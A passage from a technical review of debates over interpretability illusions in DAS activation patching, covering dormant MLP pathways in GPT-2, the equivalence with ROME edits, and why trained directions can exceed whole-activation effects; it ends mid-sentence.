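Removing the null-space part reduces the MLP direction's effect by about 70% and the residual-stream direction's effect by less than 10%. Patching the whole activation also has a large effect in the residual stream but does not have the intended effect in the MLP. In both places, however, the trained direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation and still pass the null-space check.

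The trained residual-stream direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The agreement is good evidence because the gradient comes from the attention of particular heads, while DAS used only the model's predictions. About 91% of the trained direction's length lies in the 192 dimensions that the Name Movers read, whereas a random direction would have about half. The gradient direction has 98% of its length there, as expected from its definition. Patching along the gradient direction gave an FLDD of 111.5%.

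Makelov and colleagues then asked which components write to the trained direction. Of the heads and MLPs they examined, including the layer-8 MLP, only the S-Inhibition heads wrote a different value for each name order. Examples from ordinary web text suggest that the direction plays a similar role outside the task.

The model's structure also gives a reason to trust patches in the residual stream more than patches in an MLP layer. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through the residual stream, so the position signal cannot bypass a patch there, whereas information can easily bypass an MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more than the final output. However, several of their own checks relied on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. On a task whose circuit is unknown,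 researchers would not know which 192 dimensions to keep or which heads' gradient to follow.

### Controls

A trained direction might work only because it fits details of its training prompts. Makelov and colleagues split their 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places into halves for training and testing, and tested on a sentence template that was not in the training data. All the figures above come from the test half.

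They also trained directions on a deliberately small set, with two names and one template. These directions scored much higher on their own training prompts than on the full test set, so overfitting is a danger with little data. But overfitting did not make DAS succeed at every layer, since the scores were still highest around layer 8 and stayed low in layers far from the circuit.

The MLP may also represent position in a larger subspace that a single direction only partly captures. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained 100-dimensional subspaces. The one in the MLP did somewhat better than the single direction, with an FLDD of 62%. They then split each of its 100 basis vectors into a null-space part and a remainder, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by these parts. Separating the parts should disable a dormant pathway, and the FLDD fell to 17%. In the residual stream,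 the same procedure raised the FLDD from 190% to 200%.

In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues gave an MLP random weights instead of learned ones, scaled so that its output was as large as the real layer's, and trained a direction on its hidden activations. Replacing the real layer might have made the model produce nonsense, so they kept it in place and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random layer. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had.

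DAS succeeded with a random MLP, which had learned nothing about names, because the layer receives the position signal and can write to where the Name Movers read. Its success in the real layer is therefore no evidence that training gave that layer a role in the task. Geiger and colleagues had earlier seen DAS scores rise on random networks with very large hidden layers, but in this experiment the rest of the model is trained and performs the task.

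### Changing which fact the model recalls

The second demonstration concerns facts such as which city a landmark is in. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits to facts, choosing facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. The pairs cover eight relations, and both facts in a pair share a relation, as the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts do. For each pair, they trained a direction in the hidden activations of an MLP layer and patched along it at the last token of the landmark's name. They repeated this in layers throughout the model.

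The pattern was the same as in the name task, but stronger. Patching along the trained directions often made the model give the other landmark's city. Removing the null-space part eliminated this effect, and patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the logit difference between the two cities.

The difference between the two landmarks' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the trained direction, but only about 0.4 with the other part. Most of the variation that the patch copied therefore had no effect on the layer's output. These directions are less general than the one in the name task because each was fitted to a single pair of facts. They show that a patch can change a fact in this way, but not that one direction would work for many landmarks.

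### Why a fact can be edited where it is not stored

The factual experiment also helps with an older puzzle about what a successful edit shows about where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues had used their noise-and-restore experiments to decide where GPT-2 XL stores facts, and then introduced ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. ROME's success at a layer does not by itself show that the layer stored the fact.

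*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It measured success by the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. For individual facts, the layer identified by noise and restoration barely predicted where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8%. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL.

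Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left the mechanism to future work, and Makelov and colleagues propose one. ROME makes a rank-one edit, which means that it adds the product of two vectors to the output matrix of the MLP:

$$W_{out}' = W_{out} + a\,b^\top$$

For a hidden activation $x$, the edit adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to the layer's output. The vector $b$ determines how strongly the edit responds to $x$, and $a$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream. ROME chooses both vectors so that the layer produces the new answer for the chosen subject and otherwise changes as little as possible.

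A patch along a direction $v$ has the same form, since it adds $(p_A - p_B)\,W_{out}v$, a number times a fixed vector. In practice a unit vector is too short to match ROME, so Makelov and colleagues considered a close relative of patching in which $v$ can have any length:

$$x' = x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

This adds $-(v^\top x)\,W_{out}v$ to the layer's output. To imitate ROME, $W_{out}v$ must point along $a$, and $v^\top x$ must rise and fall with $b^\top x$, with the opposite sign. Every $v$ that meets the first condition has the form

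$$v = \alpha\,W_{out}^{+}a + u, \qquad W_{out}\,u = 0$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $W_{out}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which here returns a hidden vector that $W_{out}$ maps to $a$. The first term writes the new answer. The term $u$ lies in the null space and writes nothing, so one can choose it freely to make $v^\top x$ follow $b^\top x$. As in the name task, one component of $v$ responds to the input and the other changes the output.

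Makelov and colleagues computed such a $v$ for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions had similar rewrite scores and disturbed the model's activations by a similar amount, and the cosine similarity between $v$ and $b$ was near 1 or −1. Removing the null-space term reduced every rewrite score to below 0.001. An edit in these layers can therefore work even if the layer did not store the fact, by using differences between subjects that the layer's original output ignores.

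They also proved a result in the other direction. For any patch from prompt A into prompt B along $v$, there is a rank-one edit that gives the MLP the same output at the patched token. One sets

$$a = (p_A - p_B)\,W_{out}v, \qquad b^\top act_B = 1$$

so that the extra term $(b^\top act_B)\,a$ equals the change that the patch makes. The edit is permanent and affects every token, so the proof does not guarantee the same final answer. When they tried it on the factual patches, however, the edits and the patches changed the model's answers almost equally often.

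Activating a dormant pathway is not a problem for editing, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that layer. The explanation is convincing for the layers where the match is close, though some of those layers may also store facts. Makelov and colleagues also did not check whether the two interventions have the same effect on related facts, such as the country of a landmark whose city has been edited.

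### Why other MLP layers should contain such directions

Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways to occur well beyond these two cases. Suppose one component writes a two-valued feature to the residual stream along a direction $r$, and a later component reads it there. An MLP layer lies between them, but the model does not use it for the task. They argue that this layer's hidden activations are likely to contain a dormant direction that can change the answer and a disconnected direction that tracks the feature, which together make a misleading patch.

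Finding a direction that can change the answer takes only linear algebra. The layer has to be able to write along $r$, and the hidden direction $W_{out}^{+}r$ does this, since

$$W_{out}\,W_{out}^{+}\,r = r$$

The equation holds whenever $W_{out}$ has full rank, meaning that its outputs can point in any direction of the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found that the matrices in all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small have full rank. Concluding that this direction is dormant also requires assuming that the model does not use the layer for the task. In that case, the direction's natural values should hardly depend on the feature.

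The disconnected direction is harder to establish. The MLP receives the feature and the matrix $W_{in}$ preserves it, but the nonlinear function that follows could scramble it. Makelov and colleagues proved that two groups of activations remain linearly separable if the nonlinear step, followed by projection onto the null space, preserves the inner products between differences of activations up to a positive factor.

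They then measured how closely this condition holds on web text in GPT-2 Small. A linear fit between the inner products before and after the step had an $r^2$ of about 0.8 or more in every layer except layer 0. This is a good fit, but the proof assumes an exact one, so applying its conclusion to real activations is an extrapolation.

A more direct test supports part of this claim. Makelov and colleagues added or subtracted a small multiple of a random direction in the residual stream, then trained a classifier to predict which they had done from the MLP's hidden activations. The classifier was right 87% of the time when the push was 1% of the stream's typical length, and 69% when it was 0.01%. But the classifier could use the whole hidden activation, whereas for a disconnected direction the feature has to be detectable in the null-space part alone.

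How often models contain this arrangement is a matter of judgement. The circuits researchers have described often connect components several layers apart and skip most of the MLP layers between them. If other circuits are similar, most MLP layers lie on the path of some signal they do not process. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues call their argument that the illusion is prevalent informal, and write, "We do not prove this". The argument also includes no estimate of how large the effect of a patch would be.

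Even if these directions are common, an experiment has to search in the right place to find one. Searching the residual stream offers little chance of this, but in an intermediate MLP layer the DAS objective strongly favours such directions. If the argument is right, DAS will tend to find, in every MLP layer along the path, a direction that appears to carry the feature. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that all of these layers take part in the task, and conclude that at least some of the directions must be misleading.

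## Whether a dormant pathway is an illusion or a discovery

Makelov and colleagues call the direction they found in the layer-8 MLP an illusion. Wu and colleagues, including the five people who wrote the DAS paper, rejected that word in a reply published in January 2024. They accept the algebra behind the mixed direction, but regard it as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information. They find the evidence from GPT-2 weak and would treat stronger examples as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

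Calling an explanation illusory requires some idea of the true one, which Makelov and colleagues admit is hard to define for a neural network. They therefore rely on what they observed. The patch loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer has no such effect. DAS also finds a direction with an even stronger effect in a layer with random weights. They find it implausible that the layer contains two working features that cancel, because the same would then have to hold in every MLP layer along the signal's path.

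### The null-space check on a direction both sides trust

Wu and colleagues test the null-space check on the three-unit network, where the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output weights are $w_2 = (0, 2, 1)$. Makelov and colleagues present $h_3$ as the unit that carries the input to the output. But the direction $v = (0, 0, 1)$ has a large part in the null space of $w_2$. The row space, which is everything at right angles to the null space, is the line along $w_2$. Projecting $v$ onto it gives

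$$v_{row} = \frac{v^\top w_2}{w_2^\top w_2}\,w_2 = (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2), \qquad v_{null} = (0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8)$$

For a patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$, the hidden states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$. The projection of this difference on $v_{row}$ is 0.8, so the patch adds $0.8 \times (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16)$. The output rises by $2 \times 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.8$, from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching $h_3$ itself raises it to 5. The patch along $v_{row}$ has only 20% of the effect of patching $h_3$, so $h_3$ would count as illusory.

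However, this calculation uses a vector of length 0.45 in a formula that assumes length 1. The length enters the formula twice, once in the projection and once when the result is added, so the patch shrinks to $0.45^2 \approx 20\%$ of its full size. Rescaled to unit length, the row-space part is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The patch then adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ and the output is 5, which is the full effect.

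Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales both parts. They expect the rescaling to make the apparent illusion even larger, but the rescaling removes it. Their formula for the lost effect assumes that the two parts add up to $v$, which is no longer true after rescaling.

The rescaled check does no better on the mixed direction, which it ought to catch:

| Direction | Output after patching it | Row-space part as it stands | Row-space part rescaled |
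|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass because the row space has only one dimension. For any starting direction, the rescaled row-space part lies along $w_2$, and patching along it has the same effect as patching the whole hidden state. As Tanyel and Ayvaz note, the mixed direction also has exactly that effect, so comparing effect sizes cannot show that it is misleading. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. The example therefore cannot show that the check rejects faithful directions or that it detects misleading ones. It does show that a large null-space part is not by itself a sign of an illusion, since $h_3$ has one of length 0.89.

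In GPT-2 Small, the row space of $W_{out}$ has 768 dimensions, and there the rescaled check can tell directions apart. Let $s$ be the share of the projected difference $p_A - p_B$ that comes from $v_{row}$. If the later layers respond linearly, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of the rescaled row-space part}}{\text{effect of } v} = \frac{s}{\lVert v_{row} \rVert^2}$$

The effect drops only if the null-space part supplies more of the difference than its share of the squared length. For the layer-8 direction, the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% implies that $s$, the share of the difference supplied by $v_{row}$, is about 0.16, although $v_{row}$ makes up about 0.56 of the squared length. The disconnected null-space part therefore supplies most of the difference, as Makelov and colleagues say.

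Wu and colleagues also make a broader and more convincing point, that nothing keeps natural activations out of the null space of the next component. In the three-unit network, inputs produce only states of the form $(x, 0, x)$, and 90% of the squared length of such a state lies in the null space. A feature that an MLP uses will usually vary partly within the null space too. The rescaled check accounts for this, because if $v$ points exactly along the difference between the two prompts, $s$ equals $\lVert v_{row} \rVert^2$ and the ratio is 1. Their point is therefore a good reason not to judge a direction by the size of its null-space part, but it does not undermine the result in GPT-2.

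They also object to inferring causal roles from how activations are distributed, because activations can track a concept closely and have little effect on the output. That is true, but activations along a disconnected direction do this by definition. The evidence that the tracking part has no effect of its own is that $W_{out}$ maps it to zero.

### Two descriptions of one layer

Patching the whole layer-8 MLP does not shift the model's output towards the wrong name. Wu and colleagues would not conclude that the layer lacks a position feature, because a network can implement one function in several ways at once. The layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the position and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues concede that whole-layer experiments cannot exclude this, and that explanations based on components need not take precedence over those based on subspaces.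 They also cite attention heads that partly counteract other heads, so some cancellation occurs in real models.

They answer that strong features which cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. This argument is weaker than it looks, because any disconnected and dormant pair can be rewritten as two directions that cancel, so no coincidence is required. Still, it would be surprising if training had built two opposing mechanisms into every MLP layer along the path.

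The random-weights experiment is better evidence. Nobody trained that layer, so the model did not learn any features that cancel inside it. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this experiment. They could reply that a random layer also has latent causal structure, in the sense that the right change to it would affect the output. But almost any layer between two communicating components has structure in that sense, so finding it reveals very little about what GPT-2 learned to do.

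The reply draws on a theory called causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model explains a network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues stress that a model can pass this test without having the same structure as the network. Several simple models can pass for the same network, and this is more likely when the network is complex. Testing more interventions can rule some of them out. In the three-unit network, for instance, patching $h_2$ does nothing, while patching the difference direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output. Wu and colleagues expect several correct descriptions to remain for large networks.

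One could also choose between descriptions by something other than their effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that share as little information as possible. In the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, this criterion favours the original axes, because $h_2$ is constant and so shares no information with $h_1$, whereas the sum and difference directions both have the value $x/\sqrt{2}$. The paper uses this argument to defend its own patches against the charge of illusion. However, the criterion does not identify $h_3$ as the unit that matters, because $h_1$ and $h_3$ both equal $x$.

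### Whether heads and MLP layers are the right units

Suppose we treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as one component and $h_3$ as a connection that bypasses it, much as the residual stream bypasses an MLP layer. The component's output weights are now $(0, 2)$, so its row space is $h_2$ alone. The rescaled row-space part of the mixed direction is therefore $h_2$. Patching either this part or the whole component leaves the output at 1. The null-space check now exposes the mixed direction, but only because we drew a boundary between $h_2$ and $h_3$.

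Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about GPT-2 also depends on such a boundary. They write that calling the MLP direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous" if one may freely mix the activations of heads, MLP layers and the residual stream. This mixing is mathematically possible because an MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream. The next state is therefore a linear function of the layer's hidden activations and the stream together, and one can rotate the two jointly.

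They defend the boundary by pointing to what the components do. Tasks that manipulate text in the prompt, such as the name task, rely mostly on attention heads, while researchers have linked MLP layers to recalling facts and common word pairs. An explanation that mixes the two would probably be more complicated and less principled. This is a sensible reason to keep the usual units, but it rests on a preference for simpler explanations, and someone who doesn't share that preference has no mathematical reason to call the dormant pathway an illusion.

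### Flipped answers and shifted logits

Patching the MLP direction made the wrong name more likely than the right one in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as "a failure to find any relevant structure". They prefer to judge a direction by its interchange accuracy. In their earlier study of Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama model, that accuracy was about 85% even on prompts unlike the training data.

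They also show how a logit-based score can mislead. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves while the model's behaviour stays the same. The example is correct, but GPT-2 Small starts with a much larger logit difference. Its average of 3.3 corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1, so the model still gives the right name but with much less confidence.

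The reply itself gives a good reason not to equate low accuracy with the absence of structure. Wu and colleagues trained a DAS direction on each attention head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which earlier work had identified as sources of the position signal. Even together, those two scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the signal is spread over many heads. But if a head can take part in the task and still score 0%, then the MLP's score of 4% cannot by itself rule out that the MLP takes part too. Accuracy measures whether a site can change the answer alone, and the logit difference is better at detecting a partial contribution.

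Still, anyone who relied on accuracy would have avoided the mistake in this case, because nobody would present a direction that scored 4% as the model's position feature. Even a 100-dimensional subspace in the same MLP flipped only 13% of answers, and 2% once Makelov and colleagues had separated out its null-space parts. Accuracy would not have prevented the mistake as well in the factual experiment, where patching along the trained directions often changed the city.

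### Training choices and the repeated experiments

Wu and colleagues attribute the result of the factual experiment to the training. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on that same pair, which risks overfitting. A direction trained this way also matches a trivial causal model that always returns the answer to the other prompt, and many directions could do that.

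This criticism is fair if the experiment is taken as evidence about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It weakens the warning less, because the experiment still shows that a patch can change the answer through a layer where patching the whole activation has almost no effect. The conference version of the paper partly addresses the criticism, as Makelov and colleagues say there that their results suggest the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

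Overfitting does not explain the result on the name task, where the test prompts were new. Wu and colleagues repeated this experiment with 200 training pairs and a sentence template held out of training. Accuracy was close to the original, at 70% for the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for the hidden activations of the MLP. Directions trained on the inputs or outputs of MLP layers scored 0% throughout the model. Accuracy in the residual stream rose from 11% before layer 8 to 69% after it, and the output of the layer's attention block scored 48%, so attention seems to supply most of the signal. But they measured only accuracy, so they did not retest the logit result that the dispute is mainly about.

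Wu and colleagues also searched the attention layers for the indirect object's name itself, using 20-dimensional DAS subspaces. At one kind of site, patching the DAS subspace scored 13%, while patching the whole activation scored 0%. They describe this as DAS finding new alignments, but it is a warning sign by the standards of Makelov and colleagues, because the whole activation lacks the effect. Wu and colleagues do not report a null-space check for this subspace, so the result could be a discovery or an illusion.

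### Averages that hide opposite effects

Both sides rely mostly on averages over many pairs of prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two cases in which an average was misleading. In one, an SAE latent seemed important for the name task across the whole dataset, but it was involved only when the names appeared in one of the two orders. In the other, the average effect of a steering vector for support of gun rights rose smoothly with the vector's strength, but a substantial fraction of individual examples moved in the opposite direction.

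The same could be true of the claim that the whole MLP layer has no effect on the name task. Patching it gave an average logit score of −8% and never flipped the answer. If the score were +40% on half the pairs and −56% on the other half, the average would also be −8% and no answer would flip, yet the layer would affect every pair. Dormancy requires the output to stay about the same for nearly every pair, so an average near zero is not enough to establish dormancy.

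Makelov and colleagues plot the MLP's weak contribution to the position signal for individual prompts, which makes it unlikely that large opposite effects through that signal are cancelling out in the average. The plot does not rule out such effects through other routes. Reporting the spread of the patching scores, or at least the scores for each name order, would be an easy way to check.

### What both sides accept

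Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that whether a dormant pathway's effect is an illusion is "a question of interpretation", which whole-state patching cannot settle. Patching can show how much of the effect the network itself produces, but not what to call the rest. "Illusion" seems the better word when a researcher claims to have found how the model does a task, and "latent structure" when the claim is only about what an intervention could make the model do.

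The two groups disagree little on most practical matters. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the layer-8 MLP will be common. Both groups find the name position in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the MLP does much to carry it. Wu and colleagues are also open to measures other than accuracy, including logit-based ones.

Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which repeats Makelov and colleagues' advice to search in bottlenecks. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* follows that advice by patching in the residual stream, and cites the advice as a reason to trust its results. Both sides also accept that a direction can score well in a patching experiment but explain very little. Wu and colleagues say this about the directions fitted to single pairs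 of facts.

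## When part of an activation has a larger effect than the whole

In GPT-2 Small, patching along the trained direction in the layer-8 MLP shifted the logits towards the wrong name, although patching the layer's whole activation did not. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching along a direction trained with DAS usually changes the output more than patching the whole activation, even though the whole activation includes everything that the direction copies. They ask whether the extra effect comes from the network or from training the direction.

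In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) trained a DAS direction for sentiment on short movie reviews, which the model completes with words like "great" or "terrible". They scored each patch by the percentage it transferred of the logit difference between a positive and a negative review. Replacing the whole activation at every position of a layer scores exactly 100%, but in Pythia-1.4b the trained direction scored 109.8%. The difference-of-means direction scored 73.9%.

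The other result comes from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark that compared seven ways of finding a direction in Pythia models of nine sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its 29 grammatical tasks include choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject several words earlier. In the 31-million-parameter model, DAS had an average score of 5.82, compared with 2.44 for the whole activation and 1.80 for the difference of means. Across the nine sizes, the median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-activation score ranged from 2.1 to 3.1.

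### The total effect, the whole-state effect and the excess

Suppose that a patch copies values from prompt A into prompt B, and let $z$ be the logit of A's answer minus the logit of B's answer. The total effect is the change in $z$ from replacing the entire prompt:

$$T = z(A) - z(B)$$

If $z$ is −3 on the Colosseum prompt and 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, then $T$ is 7. The whole-state effect $G$ is the change in $z$ from replacing the entire activation at the chosen site, and $e(v)$ is the change from patching only along the direction $v$. The excess is $e(v) - G$. Tanyel and Ayvaz average each effect over many pairs and report the average as a multiple of $T$.

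They use $G$ as the reference because whole-state patching involves no training and only copies what the network computed at the site on prompt A. $G$ equals $T$ exactly when the site is all positions of a layer together, provided that the two prompts have the same length, or when it is the readout, which is the last layer's output at the last token. Everything that distinguishes the prompts has to pass through these activations, so replacing them gives the same output as running prompt A. An effect above $T$ at such a site is therefore larger than the effect of running the model on prompt A itself.

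At other sites, such as a single token position in a middle layer, $G$ has to be measured. It is usually smaller than $T$ but can be larger. In Pythia-410m, replacing the activations at only the adjective and verb of a movie review transferred about 120% of $T$ in two layers. Effects at such a site should therefore be compared with the site's own $G$.

### Why the effects of the parts add up

Let $\delta = act_A - act_B$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $g$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the activation. In this notation, the earlier first-order formula for a patch along a unit vector $v$ becomes

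$$e(v) \approx (g^\top v)(v^\top \delta)$$

Now take a full set of unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ at right angles to each other. The difference $\delta$ is the sum of its components along them, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(v_i) \approx g^\top \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,(v_i^\top \delta) = g^\top \delta \approx G$$

Subtracting $G$ from the effect of $v_1$ then gives

$$e(v_1) - G \approx -\sum_{i=2}^{n} e(v_i)$$

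Part of an activation has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, for example, effects of +4 and −4 cancelled.

The trained direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation even when the activation carries no other features that hold the output back. The excess therefore doesn't by itself show that the trained direction isolates the concept better. Tanyel and Ayvaz demonstrate this with a two-dimensional example. The prompts differ by $\delta = (1, 0)$, so only the concept changes, and the gradient is $g = (1, 1)$.

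| Part patched | Movement of the activation | Effect on $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| direction halfway between $\delta$ and $g$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Patching along the concept's own direction, $(1, 0)$, gives an effect of exactly 1. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two prompts are identical. The remaining direction has a negative effect only because it undoes this movement. If we change the gradient to $(0, 1)$, the whole-state effect falls to zero, and we get the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described. Their illusion therefore has the same geometry as the milder excess.

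### The range of possible effects

A researcher usually trains one direction for many pairs. The mean effect of a direction over the pairs is, to first order,

$$\mathbb{E}[e(v)] \approx v^\top M v, \qquad M = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[g\,\delta^\top + \delta\,g^\top\right]$$

As $v$ ranges over all unit vectors, $v^\top M v$ takes every value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M$. It reaches the largest, $\lambda_1$, when $v$ is the corresponding eigenvector. The eigenvalues sum to the mean of $g^\top\delta$, which is the whole-state effect. In the example above, the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, which sum to 1.

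Computing $M$ requires only the activations and one gradient per pair, which Tanyel and Ayvaz take at the midpoint between the two activations. One can therefore calculate the upper end of the range before training anything. For a single pair it is

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(g^\top\delta + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\right)$$

This is larger than $g^\top\delta$ unless $g$ and $\delta$ point in the same direction.

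At the readout, the formula becomes simpler if every pair contrasts the same two answers. The gradients of all pairs then point in almost the same direction. Let $\theta$ be the angle between that direction and the mean difference between the activations, with signs chosen so that every pair counts in the same sense. Then

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{G} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

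The ratio is 1 at 0 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees. Most of the difference between two prompts' final activations does not affect the choice between the two answers, so part of an activation can have a much larger effect than the whole.

A single direction cannot always have a larger effect than the whole activation. If two pairs depend on entirely different directions, no single direction can fully capture both, so it may reach only half of the whole-state effect. This happened on the name task with twenty different names, where even the best single direction stayed below $T$ in every model, although subspaces of 16 or more dimensions trained with DAS exceeded it.

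### How the training objective chooses the effect

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which reaches zero only when the patched model assigns probability 1 to prompt A's answer. The unpatched model assigns that answer a lower probability on prompt A, so a larger effect still lowers the loss after the patch has reproduced what the model does. Tigges and colleagues trained their direction to maximise a logit difference, which has no upper limit. Objectives like these are effect-seeking. If an objective depends only on the mean effect and always improves as that effect grows, the best direction is, by the argument above, the top eigenvector of $M$.

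To test whether the objective causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout with different objectives, starting from the same three random directions each time. They used 90 tasks and fourteen models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and analysed 1,168 combinations of model and task. With cross-entropy, DAS had an effect significantly larger than $T$ in 1,103 of them, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. When they instead minimised the squared error between the patch's effect and $T$, the effect differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0%. Training the patched model to match its next-token probabilities on prompt A gave median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$.

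The theory also predicted how large the excess could get. In the thirteen models that do not cap their final logits, the angle $\theta$ predicted the largest effect of any single direction with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. Cross-entropy DAS reached most of that maximum. The problem does not seem to disappear in larger models, since within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families the maximum grew by a median of 24 to 41% per task from the smallest to the largest of three sizes.

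Some exceptions support the explanation. On certain tasks, the answer to every prompt B is "ever", and the models give it a probability well under 1%. Most of the largest possible effect comes from lowering the logit of "ever", but cross-entropy barely rewards making an improbable word less probable. DAS therefore fell short of the maximum on these tasks, and in 27 cases it did not exceed $T$ even though some direction could have.

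Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether a second feature reduces the effect of changing the whole activation. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the two prompts often differ in noun as well as number, as with "senators" and "minister". When they built pairs that differed only in number, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as with the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. The different nouns therefore do not explain the excess, although this test does not separate grammatical number from other properties of plural words.

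The excess also remained on new prompts. On new templates for the two-name version of the name task, DAS exceeded $T$ in all 13 models tested. A held-out test removes only effects specific to the training examples. However, the excess often disappeared when the test used a different grammatical construction, mainly because no single direction could then exceed $T$ by a clear margin.

### Sites where the whole activation has almost no effect

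Every effect on the answer passes through the readout, so an excess there does not show where the network computes a feature. To study where it does, Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 78 tasks in the six smallest models, which have at most a billion parameters. They patched the last token of each part of the sentence at every second layer and trained a DAS direction at each site. After exclusions, the maps had 18,221 sites that a difference between the prompts could reach.

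Patching along the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole activation at 16,489 of these sites, with a median excess of $0.14T$. For example, one movie review begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Replacing the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer by $0.09T$, while patching along the DAS direction changed it by $0.86T$.

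The comparison could be unfair if a site matters only in combination with another one. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured $G^*$, the whole-state effect in the site's best context. They considered the effect of replacing the activation at the site alone and the effect that the site adds when they also replace the activation at one other position in the same layer, and used whichever was larger on the training pairs. The DAS effect was still larger than $G^*$ at 15,998 sites.

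At 4,300 sites, $G^*$ was not significantly above zero, but DAS had a significant effect, and it was significantly larger than $G^*$. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites off-route. The DAS effects there were mostly small, with a median of $0.04T$, but one in ten was $0.43T$ or more. A map of DAS effects would show these sites as places where the feature matters, although the network passes almost no information about it from there to the output.

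Someone could object that an off-route site contains a real feature whose effect another feature cancels. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the network receives only the net effect, which is close to zero at these sites. This is a good answer about what the site contributes to the behaviour, but the site could still contain two opposing features, a possibility that Wu and colleagues raised about the MLP in GPT-2.

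The effect of switching to a squared-error loss depended on the target. With $T$ as the target, the trained effect was still a median of $0.09T$ above $G$, about the same as the $0.11T$ for cross-entropy. This target is too high for a site that carries only part of the signal, since such a site should not produce all of $T$. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used each site's own $G$ as the target instead, the trained effects ended up close to $G$.

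Patching an untrained direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Summed over the sites outside the name task, patching along the difference of means had 0.88 times the whole-state effect, and along the mean gradient 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the whole-state effect. The excess therefore depends on which direction one patches, and training for a large effect is one way to find a direction that produces it.

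### How a patch can redirect attention

Inside the network, much of the excess comes from attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much information it copies from each position. Let $a$ be the gradient of the head's score for the patched position. Replacing the whole activation changes the score by about $a^\top\delta$. If the head does not respond to the difference between the prompts, this is zero. Patching along $v$ changes the score by $(a^\top v)(v^\top\delta)$, which can be as large as

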